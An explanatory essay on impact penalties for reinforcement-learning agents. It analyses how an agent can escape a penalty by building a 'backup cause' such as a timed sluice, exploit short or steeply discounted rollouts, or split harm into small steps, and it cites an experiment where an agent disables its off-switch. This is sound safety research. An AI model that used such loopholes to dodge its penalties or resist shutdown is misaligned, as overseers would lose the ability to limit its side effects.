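# How an agent can escape an impact penalty by building a backup cause, and which penalties prevent it

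## Impact penalties and the loophole of a self-made backup

An impact penalty is a term that a designer subtracts from an AI agent's reward when the agent changes the world, whatever its task. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action, receives a score (the reward), and learns over time to pick actions that bring more reward. Reward functions usually describe a task and leave out almost everything else people care about, and an impact penalty is a rough substitute for what they leave out.

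Most impact penalties compare what happened with what would have happened had the agent done nothing. An agent can exploit this by first arranging for some harm to occur anyway and then causing the harm itself. Its own act then makes no difference to the outcome, so the penalty for that act is zero.

### Why designers penalize impact

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list every breakable thing in advance. A reward function that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so the agent may cause a major disruption for a tiny advantage at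 its task. Amodei and colleagues also expect side effects to be bad on average, because side effects push the world away from a status quo that may already reflect what people want.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had much stronger systems in mind. A weak AI with the goal of filtering spam from an account will sort messages. A very powerful one could meet the same goal by shutting down the internet, and could meet the goal of curing a person's cancer by killing the patient. A designer can add safety clauses to such goals, but the list has to grow with the system's power. Armstrong and Levinstein would rather leave the goal simple and add a general preference for not changing the world much. A badly specified goal then does limited harm: the system makes a few more paperclips and stops there. They write the agent's utility as

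$$U = u - \mu R$$

where $u$ is the simple goal, $R$ measures impact and $\mu$ sets how much impact matters relative to the goal. They want $u$ to have an upper bound and $R$ to have none, since otherwise a big enough gain could pay for any amount of impact.

Later work applies the same subtraction at every time step. In the version of Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent receives

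$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $s_{t+1}$ is the state that actually follows. The penalty compares $s_{t+1}$ with a baseline state, $s'_{t+1}$. The deviation measure $d$ expresses the difference between the two states as a number, and $\beta$ is the penalty weight.

Some deviation measures are agent-relative (the literature says "indexical"), meaning that they depend on what the particular agent can do. Krakovna and colleagues propose one that averages, over all states of the environment, how much harder each is for the agent to reach than it would be from the baseline. Breaking a vase puts every state with that vase intact out of reach, and breaking a hundred vases puts many more out of reach. Armstrong and Levinstein consider a measure that is not agent-relative. It would describe the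 world by millions or billions of assorted variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalize the AI if their probabilities shift.

The weight determines which effects the agent will accept in exchange for reward. An agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, and Krakovna and colleagues want a weight at which the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the benefit of saving a few seconds by walking through a vase does not exceed the penalty for breaking it. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, find that the split into baseline, deviation measure and weight covers most proposals in the literature. They also warn that the weight is hard to tune. Designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does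 something useful, and a single reduction may take the agent from doing nothing to doing something unsafe.

The field still describes the approach as choosing a baseline, often one in which the agent takes no action, and penalizing deviations from it, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) does in summarizing the literature on side effects. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly considered unrequested changes by language-model agents when evaluating finished systems. One such evaluation, ToolEmu, replaces real tools with a language model that imitates them, so researchers can find risky actions without real consequences.

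### The "but for" test and backup causes

The baseline determines which changes the agent is penalized for. The starting state seems the simplest baseline, but Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent penalized for departing from it would resist every source of change, including natural processes and the actions of other agents. The usual remedy is to compare with a world in which the agent stays passive, which requires an action that counts as doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues call this action the no-op and define it as having the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. Armstrong and Levinstein compare with a world in which the AI never came on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine the start signal passing along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of interrupting it.

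Vika (2020), the forum name of Victoria Krakovna, explains in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* that a baseline describes what happens by default, whether good or bad, and is used to filter out effects the agent did not cause. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) intuitively describe a low-impact action as one that made little difference compared with what would otherwise have happened. They add that philosophers have argued about such comparisons for centuries, which suggests that baselines are hard to define.

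The counterfactual difference is how far the outcome would have differed had the agent not acted. It is a graded version of the "but for" test from law and philosophy, under which an act causes an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without the act. On the standard view, according to the philosophy paper *Counterfactual Harm*, "if A had happened, C would have occurred" is true when C occurs in all the possible worlds that contain A and are otherwise nearest to the actual one. *Counterfactual harm* (2022), a machine-learning paper with the same title, turns the predominant philosophical account of harm into a statistical measure of whether an agent's actions caused harm, and how much.

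The test fails when there is a backup cause, a process that would bring about the same outcome if the act in question did not. Suppose two boys throw stones at a window. The first stone breaks it, and the second, half a second behind, flies through the empty frame. If the first boy had not thrown, the second stone would have broken the window, so by the test the first boy did not cause the break. If the second boy had not thrown, the first stone would still have broken it, so by the test he did not cause it either. Yet the first throw plainly broke the window. Philosophers call it the actual cause, the event that actually brought about the outcome, even if something else would have done so in its absence. Some of them try to identify the actual cause by holding parts of the situation fixed.

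Giving up the counterfactual comparison also creates problems. According to *Counterfactual Harm*, the comparative account is the only one available that can deal with harms of deprivation, such as the harm of death, and rejecting it leaves a theoretical gap. Impact penalties have a similar problem, since they need the comparison to avoid penalizing the agent for changes it had nothing to do with.

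A penalty that compares the world with what would have happened had the agent done nothing has the same problem. A backup cause makes the actual state and the baseline identical, so $d$ is zero. In a court case, the second stone-thrower is usually there by chance, but an agent that maximizes reward can create the backup cause itself.

### The pond and the timer

Suppose an agent earns 10 for pumping water from a pond. Emptying the pond causes damage of 100 under the deviation measure, and the penalty weight is 1. Pumping at step 2 scores 10 − 100 = −90 and doing nothing scores 0, so the penalty keeps the agent from pumping.

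Now suppose the agent can set a timer that opens a sluice and drains the pond at step 3. It sets the timer at step 1 (the setup step) and pumps the pond dry at step 2 (the later act), so no water is left when the sluice opens. If the penalty compares the final state with the one that would have followed had the agent left the pump off at step 2, the pond is empty in both, and pumping adds no penalty. If setting the timer itself counts as a change of 1, the agent scores 10 − 1 = 9, though the pond ends up as empty as it did when the agent scored −90. The timer earns no reward on its own, because the agent is rewarded only for water it pumps, but it changes the baseline for pumping.

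| What the agent does | Reward | Charge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pumps at step 2 | 10 | 100 | −90 |
| Sets the timer, then pumps | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| The same, if emptying the pond one step sooner counts as 4 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| The same, if setting the timer costs the full damage it will do | 10 | 100 | −90 |

To state the general condition, let $G$ be the gain from the later act and $D$ the damage. Let $s$ be the charge for the setup step, and let $r$ (no longer the task reward) be the charge for whatever difference the later act still makes once the backup is in place, such as the pond being empty one step sooner. With a weight of 1, the agent that uses the trick scores $G - s - r$. That beats doing nothing if $G > s + r$. It beats acting openly, which scores $G - D$, if $s + r < D$. The trick is the best of the three options when both hold:

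$$s + r < \min(G, D)$$

In the pond example the threshold is 10, so a penalty only has to cancel the gain, not match the whole damage of 100, to make the timer pointless. Where $G$ exceeds $D$, the agent would have pumped openly anyway, and the timer only lets it do the same harm with a smaller penalty.

A small penalty on the setup is therefore not enough. Commenting on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Stuart Armstrong makes a similar objection to a proposed fix for agents that build a second machine to act for them. He argues that the penalty is zero once the machine is built, so the one-time penalty for building it has to outweigh everything the agent then does unpenalized.

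Raising the penalty weight $\beta$ mostly fails to close the loophole. Open pumping no longer gives the agent a net gain once $\beta$ exceeds $G/D$, which is 0.1. The timer still gives a net gain until $\beta$ reaches $G/(s+r)$, which is 10 when $s$ is 1 and $r$ is 0. Between those values, the penalty will pass a test in a world without a timer but fail once a timer is available. A weight of 10 removes the gain from the timer, but then any change of size 1 wipes out the whole reward for the task, so the agent will do very little. If $s + r$ is zero, no weight removes the gain from the timer.

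To close the loophole, a penalty has to raise $s$ or $r$. It can raise $s$ by penalizing the setup step for what the timer will do, which requires a forecast. It can raise $r$ by penalizing the later act even though a backup exists. *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures*, a forum post, uses a strict version of the second approach. If a large asteroid is about to strike the Earth, an agent under the post's rule avoids the penalty for causing the same impact only if it does so on the same time step, in the same way and on the same objects. Under this rule, emptying the pond at step 2 is a different event from emptying it at step 3, and $r$ goes up to the full 100. The post assumes an agent that can simulate the alternatives exactly. Its requirement is also much harder to meet for an asteroid than for a sluice, since an agent that builds its own backup can choose when the backup goes off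 and what it hits.

### Engineered backups and found ones

The timer is an engineered backup, which the agent created, while the asteroid is a found backup. Suppose a storm is going to breach the bank of the pond at step 3 whatever the agent does. Once again, pumping at step 2 makes no difference to the final state, but this time a penalty of zero seems right, because the water would have been lost anyway and now somebody gets some use out of it.

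Penalizing agents for outcomes that were coming anyway also produces bad behavior. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry customer, and the agent can reach its goal equally fast whether or not it touches the dish. With the starting state as the baseline, and with either of the two deviation measures that are sensitive to the size of a change, the agents took the sushi off the belt. They did so because the customer's meal would have counted as a change to the world, and the same incentive would lead an agent by the pond to try to stop the storm.

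A backup cause that the agent finds rather than builds can also exempt it from a penalty it should receive. Krakovna and colleagues mention an agent that drives a car along a winding road. At any moment, doing nothing would end in a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

One of Vika's examples falls in between. An agent driving a car accelerates toward its destination, and the car then keeps rolling by default toward a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. The agent sped up to make progress, not to avoid a penalty. But its earlier action has made hitting the pedestrian the default outcome, so a penalty that compares each action with doing nothing at that moment gives it no reason to brake. An agent can evidently escape the penalty for a harm without planning to, which will be a problem for any rule that looks for intent.

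An engineered backup also differs from offsetting, in which the agent undoes its effects to return to the baseline. An agent that pushes a vase off a table and then catches it leaves the vase intact. In the pond case the harm remains, and the baseline now includes it.

### Why a more capable agent is better placed

Setting the timer takes more skill than pumping, because the agent has to predict what the penalty will use as its baseline and know of a process that would do the harm on its own and takes little effort to start. Amodei and colleagues remark that an agent may need to be quite sophisticated to exploit its reward function in a dangerous way, and suggest that this is one reason the problem had received so little study by 2016. One commenter on the clinginess post worries that an intelligent agent could probably optimize hard while avoiding the penalties, for instance by exploiting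 technicalities in how the system recognizes objects.

Let $B$ be the set of backups that an agent knows how to build. By the condition above, the loophole is closed only if $s + r$ is at least $\min(G, D)$ for every backup in $B$, so the backup with the lowest $s + r$ decides whether the condition holds. Learning to build more kinds of backup can reduce the lowest $s + r$ but never raise it, so an agent can open the loophole by becoming more skilled. Naiff and Goel argue similarly about penalties on lost options. They say that a powerful enough agent has so many actions available that it can do something drastic and still keep its ability to reach its goals.

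Making the agent worse at prediction is a poor remedy because, as Lindner and colleagues point out, an agent needs to predict the consequences of its actions to avoid side effects. They conclude that agents that predict well need a correspondingly intelligent penalty.

These points rest on argument, and there is little experimental evidence so far. Krakovna and colleagues tested simple learning agents in grid worlds of a few squares, designed to reveal interference with other processes, offsetting, and indifference to the size of a change. They do not claim a complete solution, and good results in such worlds are weak evidence about an agent that can set timers. Naiff and Goel list as an open question whether existing measures break with a capable enough agent.

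### The main choices of baseline

Designers have mostly chosen among three baselines. The starting-state baseline is the state of the world when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Vika described the stepwise baseline in 2020 as the choice people then considered best, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still adopts it, on the grounds that the agent is not penalized repeatedly for the effects of a single action or penalized at all for not acting. The pond example also uses this baseline, so at step 2 the penalty compares pumping with a world that already contains the timer.

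## Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment

The stepwise inaction baseline leaves out only the agent's latest action, so the baseline state and the actual state both include the effects of everything the agent did earlier. Krakovna and colleagues write the baseline as $s_t^{(t-1)}$, the state the world would be in at time $t$ if the agent had behaved as it did for $t-1$ steps and then done nothing on step $t$.

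Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced this baseline in *Conservative Agency* to remove an incentive for agents to undo what they were rewarded for doing. In their example, a robot earns reward for rescuing things people have thrown out by mistake. Suppose it rescues a vase. The vase would be gone if the robot had never acted, so a penalty that uses the inaction baseline applies on every step that the vase survives. The robot's best plan may be to rescue the vase, collect the reward and then dispose of the vase anyway. The stepwise baseline penalizes the rescue only once, on the step when it happens. After that, the vase is safe by default, and throwing it away would be a new change with its own penalty.

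The stepwise baseline also gives the agent no reason to interfere with other people. In the sushi restaurant, the customer eats whether or not the agent acts on this step, so the meal adds nothing to the penalty.

Small experiments support this. Turner and colleagues compared their full design with versions that changed one design choice, and the full design got the best outcome in all five grid worlds they tested. With the inaction baseline, the agent rescued a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back on the belt, where it would break. With the starting-state baseline, it blocked a pallet that was on its way to a person. Krakovna and colleagues tried three deviation measures in a similar vase world, where the agent earned a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt. Several penalties with the inaction baseline led the agent to put the vase back, but none with the stepwise baseline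 did.

### Delayed harm in the one-step comparison

In its basic form, the stepwise baseline compares the world immediately after an action with the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing at that step. Vika gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. Just after the agent lets go, the vase is intact in both worlds, though in one of them it is in the air. When it hits the ground a few steps later, doing nothing at that moment would not have saved it, so the breakage is already part of the baseline and the agent is never penalized for it. The same thing happens in an example from Krakovna and colleagues, in which the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase breaks when it reaches the end.

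These agents don't need a backup cause, because delaying the harm is enough to avoid the penalty for it. An agent at the pond could put its pump on a timer, do nothing while the pump runs, and be penalized only for setting the timer.

If the agent earns its 10 only for pumping by hand, it needs the sluice as a backup and has to time it correctly. With the sluice set to open at step 3, as in the original example, the bare comparison gives pumping at step 2 the full penalty of 100, because without pumping the water would still be there at the end of that step. But the agent can set the sluice to open late in step 2, just after it pumps. The pond is then empty at the end of the step whether or not the agent pumps, and the agent scores 9 as before.

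One might hope to fix this by comparing what the agent could still achieve in each world, since that depends on the future. Turner and colleagues use a measure of this kind, which they call attainable utility preservation. They give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and charge it for any change in how well it could pursue them:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

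Here $\varnothing$ is the no-op, and $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent could collect under auxiliary goal $i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued that goal as well as possible.

Turner and colleagues show how a one-step comparison of these values penalizes too little. Suppose the agent will shut down permanently unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. With a discount factor $\gamma$, which makes each later step count a little less, disabling the switch at step 1 has a value of $1/(1-\gamma)$, and doing nothing has a value of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ because the agent could still disable the switch at step 2. The difference is only 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 in their experiments. Their agent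 with the one-step comparison disabled the switch at penalty weights up to 1 and never completed its task at higher weights.

For the same reason, this comparison doesn't protect the pond. Suppose the auxiliary goal is to keep the pond full, and the agent can cancel the timer at step 2 but no later. Setting the timer at step 1 brings no penalty, because the agent could still cancel it. Pumping at step 2 brings almost none, because after a no-op it would be too late to cancel and the pond would drain anyway. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* also builds its penalty from a one-step difference, $Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)$, with values that come from imagined situations, so it may have the same weakness.

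### Inaction rollouts

The standard fix is the inaction rollout, a prediction of how the world develops if the agent does nothing from now on. The penalty compares the rollout from the current state with the rollout from the baseline state. If the agent has just put a vase on the belt and the vase will break two steps later, the vase is broken at that step in the first rollout but not in the second.

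Krakovna and colleagues combine the predicted states into what they call a rollout value:

$$RV_x(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, V_x\big(s_{t+k}^{(t)}\big)$$

The state $s_{t+k}^{(t)}$ is the one that follows $s_t$ after $k$ no-ops, and $V_x$ is its value by some standard $x$. In relative reachability, the deviation measure from the previous section, each $x$ is a state of the environment and $V_x$ is how easily the agent could reach it. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes the weights add up to one, so the rollout value is an average over the future in which nearer steps count for more. The charge is then

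$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(RV_x(s'_t) - RV_x(s_t)\big)$$

where $s'_t$ is the baseline state and $w_x$ is the weight on each standard. The function $f$ either keeps only losses, by replacing negative differences with zero, or takes the absolute value, so that gains cost as much as losses.

Turner and colleagues also use rollouts but compare them at a single later step. Krakovna and colleagues note that this is simpler to compute but leaves out any effect that comes after that step. Either way, the penalty needs a model of the environment, but Vika points out that the model only has to predict what happens when the agent does nothing.

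### Why full rollouts charge for the timer

A full rollout closes the loophole under certain assumptions. The derivation here is original working rather than a published result. Let $W(t)$ be the final damage if the agent acts as it did up to and including step $t$ and then does nothing. The rollout from the current state ends with damage $W(t)$. The rollout from the baseline ends with damage $W(t-1)$, because doing nothing on step $t$ and ever after is the same as stopping after step $t-1$. The charge for step $t$ is therefore $W(t) - W(t-1)$. Adding up the charges over $T$ steps, every term in the middle cancels:

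$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[W(t)-W(t-1)\big] = W(T)-W(0)$$

$W(T)$ is the damage at the end of the agent's whole plan, and $W(0)$ is the damage that would have occurred if the agent had never acted.

| After step | Timer plan: $W(t)$ | Charge | Open pumping: $W(t)$ | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Setting the timer moves the charge from step 2 to step 1 but leaves the total at 100. In the terms of the previous section, the setup charge $s$ rises to the full damage, so a remaining charge $r$ of zero no longer helps the agent. Both plans score −90, so the agent leaves the pond alone.

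The sum also gives the right result when the agent finds a backup cause rather than building one. If a storm is going to breach the bank anyway, $W(0)$ is already 100, so the total charge is zero and the agent may pump. The penalty distinguishes the two cases without any rule about who built the backup or why.

Stuart Armstrong came to a similar view in an exchange with Vika about agents that build a second machine to act for them. He observed that rollouts in effect turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that starts when the agent builds the machine. Vika argued that the penalty for building it will therefore reflect whatever impact the machine later has.

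The derivation assumes that the rollouts run until every effect has occurred and weight late damage as heavily as early damage. It also assumes that the predictions are correct, including those about devices the agent has just built. If the penalty uses a model that doesn't connect the timer to the sluice, $W(1)$ is 0 and the timer adds no penalty.

Chance does less harm to the argument. If $W$ stands for expected damage, the charges still add up to the right total on average.

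The last assumption is that a step that reduces the damage receives a negative penalty, $W(t) - W(t-1)$. The measures of Krakovna and colleagues and of Turner and colleagues never give negative penalties. The total therefore can't be lower than $W(T) - W(0)$, so the loophole stays closed, but the agent is sometimes penalized for harm that never happens.

### Rollouts that end too soon

Suppose the penalty compares the two worlds after $k$ further no-ops, as in the single-step version. With $k = 1$, the penalty for setting the timer at step 1 depends on the pond at the end of step 2. The sluice hasn't opened yet, so the pond is full in both worlds. The penalty for pumping at step 2 depends on the pond at the end of step 3, when it is empty in both. The agent receives no penalty for either action and scores 9 again. With $k = 2$, the first comparison is at the end of step 3, so the agent receives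 a penalty of 100 for setting the timer and the plan fails.

The agent can respond by setting the sluice to open at step 4. The comparison for the timer then falls at the end of step 3, before the sluice opens, and the comparison for pumping falls at the end of step 4, after it has opened. In general, if the agent sets the timer at step $a$, pumps at step $b$ and has the sluice open at step $c$, the trick works when

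$$a + k < c \le b + k$$

The agent sets the timer before it pumps, so $a$ is less than $b$ and there is always a suitable $c$. The agent can have the sluice open exactly $k$ steps after it pumps. With a longer rollout, it only needs a backup with a longer delay.

This weakness arises because the horizon moves forward with the agent. If every comparison is instead made at one fixed date, such as the end of step 9, the penalties add up to the damage that exists on that date, by the same cancellation as before. An agent that empties the pond before step 9 then receives the full penalty, whatever timers it sets. Harm that arrives after step 9 still goes unpenalized, but the agent can't use it to escape the penalty for an earlier act. In their experiments, Turner and colleagues had the agent model each action followed by no-ops until time step 9, which seems to describe a fixed date, while Krakovna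 and colleagues describe the method as looking a set number of steps past the present. Turner and colleagues report that rollout length made no difference to their results as long as it allowed for the relevant interaction. One would expect this in grid worlds where the agent cannot choose how long its effects take.

Running every rollout to the end of time would avoid the problem, but Lindner and colleagues point out that many real environments are chaotic, so almost any action leads to a very different future from a no-op. The penalty would then be high for almost every action, which makes the weight even harder to tune. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes, averaged over all disturbances that don't come from the agent, instead of comparing two particular futures. When they wrote, they knew of no impact penalty that did this. The suggestion would help with the pond, because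 a timer changes the probability that the pond will be empty next month far more than a stray footstep does.

Lindner and colleagues also object to filling the rollout with no-ops. An agent considering a jump has to predict what would happen if it jumped and then did nothing, not even prepare to land. They would prefer the rollout after an action to follow another policy, such as the agent's current one, while the baseline still assumes inaction.

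With that change, pumping the pond openly would incur twice the penalty of setting the timer. An agent that plans to pump openly at step 2 and does nothing at step 1 is penalized 100 at step 1, because its current policy leads to an empty pond and the baseline leads to a full one. It is penalized another 100 when it pumps. An agent that sets the timer at step 1 is penalized 100 then and nothing at step 2, because by then the baseline also leads to an empty pond. The no-op rollout poorly describes what the agent will do, but the cancellation depends on it.

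### Rollouts that discount the future too steeply

The formula from Krakovna and colleagues has no cutoff, but it multiplies damage that is $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$. Let $\gamma$ be 0.99, and suppose the agent sets the sluice to open in 300 steps. Treat the timer itself as too small a change to count. The charge for setting it is

$$100 \times 0.99^{300} \approx 4.9$$

The agent then waits and pumps one step before the sluice opens. Pumping at that point only empties the pond one step sooner, so the penalty for it is $(1 - 0.99) \times 100 = 1$. The agent gets a reward of 10 and a total penalty of 5.9, for a net gain of about 4.1. With these numbers, the reward exceeds the total penalty when the sluice is at least 240 steps away.

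This assumes that the agent values a reward 300 steps from now as much as an immediate one. If it discounts its own reward at the rate used in the rollouts, pumping is worth $0.99^{299} \times 9$, or about 0.4, when it sets the timer. With a penalty of 4.9, it would lose about 4.5 overall.

Matching rates protect the pond in general, because the charges then add up in a discounted form. Let $c_t$ be the charge at step $t$, $X(\tau)$ the damage present at time $\tau$, and $X_0(\tau)$ the damage that would be present at that time if the agent had never acted. Then

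$$\sum_t \gamma^t c_t = (1-\gamma)\sum_\tau \gamma^\tau \big[X(\tau) - X_0(\tau)\big]$$

so the agent pays exactly for the damage that it adds, with early damage and late damage weighted as it weights its own rewards. Trouble starts when the agent is more patient than the forecast. A designer could easily cause this by accident, for example by scoring the agent on its total reward over a long episode while discounting the rollouts to limit errors in prediction.

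Krakovna and colleagues use the same symbol for the agent's discount factor and the one in the rollouts, so the two rates match on paper. An error in the step-by-step version of the rollout value, which they print beside the sum, could undo this in practice. They give it as $(1-\gamma)\,[\,V_x(s) + \gamma\, RV_x(s^+)\,]$, where $s^+$ is the state one no-op after $s$. This applies the factor $(1-\gamma)$ again at every step, so it doesn't reproduce the sum. The correct form is $(1-\gamma)\,V_x(s) + \gamma\, RV_x(s^+)$. The error is probably a slip in the notation, but code that followed the printed version with $\gamma$ at 0.99 would give each further step about a hundredth of the weight of the one before. The agent would then get almost no penalty for a sluice set to open two steps ahead.

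Averaging over time gives the agent another way to escape the penalty, even when the rates match. The penalty applies $f$ to the difference between two averages, so a gain at one time can cancel a loss at another. Suppose the measure gives a full pond a value of 100 and an overfull pond a higher value. An agent can arrange for the pond to stay about 5 percent overfull for 300 steps and for the sluice to drain it afterwards, which leaves the average almost unchanged. The penalty is zero for the setup and about 1 for the later act. The forum post *(In)action rollouts* describes a stricter measure that applies $f$ to the difference at each future step and then adds up the results, so the gain from overfilling no longer cancels the loss from draining.

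### Limits on single steps

The cancellation also requires the designer to add the charges up. Many safety rules instead set a limit for each action, because it is natural to ignore small effects and stop an agent only when it is about to do something drastic. Suppose an agent may take any action with a charge below 5, and such actions are not penalized. Setting the timer in one action would exceed the limit. But if the agent can loosen the sluice gate a little at a time, so that each step raises the chance of the gate opening by 2 percentage points, each step adds an expected damage of only 2. After fifty steps the gate is certain to open, and the agent can pump the pond dry without any penalty.

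A penalty that subtracts every charge from the reward would have subtracted 2 on each of the fifty steps, or 100 in total, and the plan would score −90. The designer could also keep the limit and apply it to a running total. But one advantage of the stepwise baseline is that, as Vika notes, one can compute it from the previous state alone. A running total depends on the agent's history, so the agent's state would have to include it.

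Adding up the penalties also requires them to be in the same units throughout. Turner and colleagues divide each penalty by the agent's total ability to pursue its auxiliary goals after a no-op, so that the size of the penalty doesn't depend on how the designer scaled those goals. An agent with ten times that ability gets a tenth of the penalty for the same absolute change, so it has some reason to become more capable before it does damage. But their measure also penalizes the increase in ability, since it counts gains as well as losses, and whether this outweighs the later reduction depends on the case.

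### Harm the agent has already paid for

Even with perfect rollouts, the agent is penalized for a delayed harm when it makes the harm the default, and letting the harm happen afterward adds no penalty. This matters even for an agent that isn't trying to escape the penalty, such as Vika's driving agent from the previous section, which accelerates on its way from A to B and then rolls by default toward a pedestrian at a red light. When the agent accelerates, the rollout contains the collision, so the agent is penalized then. That penalty is the same whether the agent later stops or hits the pedestrian. If the measure penalizes any difference from the default, stopping adds a further penalty.

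No penalty weight makes the agent drive to B and stop at the light. Suppose reaching B is worth 50 and the penalty for the predicted collision is 30. Accelerating and running the light then scores 20. If the measure penalizes any difference from the default, stopping for the pedestrian adds another penalty of 30 and lowers the score to −10. If it penalizes only losses, stopping adds no penalty but takes time, so even a slight preference for arriving early makes the agent drive on. Raising the weight until the collision penalty exceeds 50 keeps the car parked at A.

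Lindner and colleagues discuss a milder case, in which an agent opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door behind it does not reduce that penalty.

An agent that builds a backup incurs the full penalty for it in advance, which the derivation shows is enough to make the timer pointless. But an agent may have a good reason to accept that penalty. Suppose the operator of the pond offers a reward of 150 for a test of the timer, and the agent is supposed to cancel it before the sluice opens. Setting the timer earns 150 and incurs a penalty of 100, so the agent will do it. Cancelling earns nothing, while pumping the pond dry at step 2 now earns another 10 with no penalty.

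The agent would cancel the timer if that took 100 off its total penalty, and it would brake if that took 30 off. With these reductions, the penalties would add up to exactly $W(T) - W(0)$, which is a comparison with a world in which the agent never acted. But if the measure counts a rescued vase as a change, the robot would also reduce its penalty by throwing the vase away again.

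## Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted

A penalty can keep the timer out of its baseline by comparing against a world the agent has not touched. The starting-state baseline, $s'_t = s_0$, and the inaction baseline, $s'_t = s_t^{(0)}$, both do this. They differ by whatever happens without the agent between the start and time $t$, such as changes in the weather and other people's decisions.

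Nothing else happens in the pond example, so the pond is full under both baselines. An agent that pumps openly empties the pond and gets a penalty of 100. Setting the timer first doesn't reduce this penalty, because neither comparison world contains a timer. If the timer counts as a change of 1, an agent that sets it scores −91, compared with −90 for open pumping and 0 for doing nothing.

This penalty doesn't require predicting what the timer will do, as an inaction rollout does. It only has to detect that the pond is empty. However, the deviation measure must increase with the damage, and some agent-relative measures give weaker protection once the agent can build a second machine to act for it.

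Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, recommend comparing with inaction from the start because it reliably discourages delayed harm. Their penalty takes the form of an extra reward for being able to complete tasks that somebody might set the agent later, so an agent that breaks a vase loses the reward for every future task that needs the vase. They weight this reward by $1-\gamma$ on ordinary steps and by 1 on the last step, as if the current task could end at any step with probability $1-\gamma$. A loss that begins at step $t$ and lasts until the final step $T$ then has a total discounted weight of

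$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=t}^{T-1}\gamma^k + \gamma^T = \gamma^t$$

so a permanent loss costs the same as a single charge on the step when it occurs. Without this weighting, the agent would pay 100 again on every step that the pond stayed empty. The timer saves nothing in either case.

### Interference with other people's changes

The starting-state baseline also penalizes the agent for changes other people make, as in the sushi restaurant example. Suppose a farmer owns the pond and plans to drain it, and the agent would lose 20 points by stopping her. If it does nothing, it gets a 100-point penalty for the empty pond, so it ends up 80 points better off by stopping her.

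Krakovna and colleagues call this interference and give a formal test for it. The test removes the task reward, so that the agent receives only the extra term, and checks whether any policy scores higher than the default course of action. If one does, the agent has a reason to depart from the default even when it has no task.

Their smallest example has two states. By default the world moves from the first state to the second and can't return, but the agent can keep it in the first. With no baseline, the agent's reward depends on how easily it could reach each state if a future task required it. The agent can reach both states from the first, so keeping the world there gives it more reward unless a future task is at least $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as likely to involve the second state as the first. When $\gamma$ is 0.99, that is at least a hundred times as likely.

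In the sushi restaurant, agents trained on the exact version of this reward took the dish from the customer once per episode without a baseline and never with one. When a small neural network estimated the reward, agents took the dish an average of 0.64 times per episode without a baseline and 0.05 times with one.

A penalty can also fail to cause interference because it no longer has any effect. In the 2018 experiments of Krakovna and colleagues, one penalty measured only how hard it was to get back to the starting state. The sushi moved along the belt whatever the agent did, so the starting state was unreachable and the penalty stayed at its maximum. An agent in that position can do further irreversible damage without increasing its penalty. In the 2020 experiments, some tasks required the agent to collect coins that then disappeared, which made the starting state unreachable. Agents with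 a reward for keeping the starting state reachable pushed as many boxes into bad positions as agents with no such reward.

The inaction baseline removes the agent's reason to stop the farmer, because she drains the pond in the comparison world too. In the 2020 version, a hypothetical reference agent does nothing until the moment of comparison, then attempts the same future task as the real agent. The real agent earns the reward for that task only when both have finished. If the real agent needs $N$ steps and the reference agent needs $N'$, the reward is $\gamma^{\max(N,N')}$. This can't exceed $\gamma^{N'}$, which the real agent would get by doing nothing before the comparison, so the agent gains no reward by interfering.

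The proof assumes a world without chance. Suppose a storm breaches the bank of the pond in one year out of ten, and the baseline is an average over all years, with an expected damage of 10. In a stormy year, an idle agent would receive a penalty of 90 for damage it did not cause, so it would have a reason to counteract the storm. Krakovna and colleagues want the comparison to use the same weather in both worlds. A simulator can do this by rerunning with the same random numbers, but they find it unclear how to do it outside a simulator.

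### Offsetting by hand and by device

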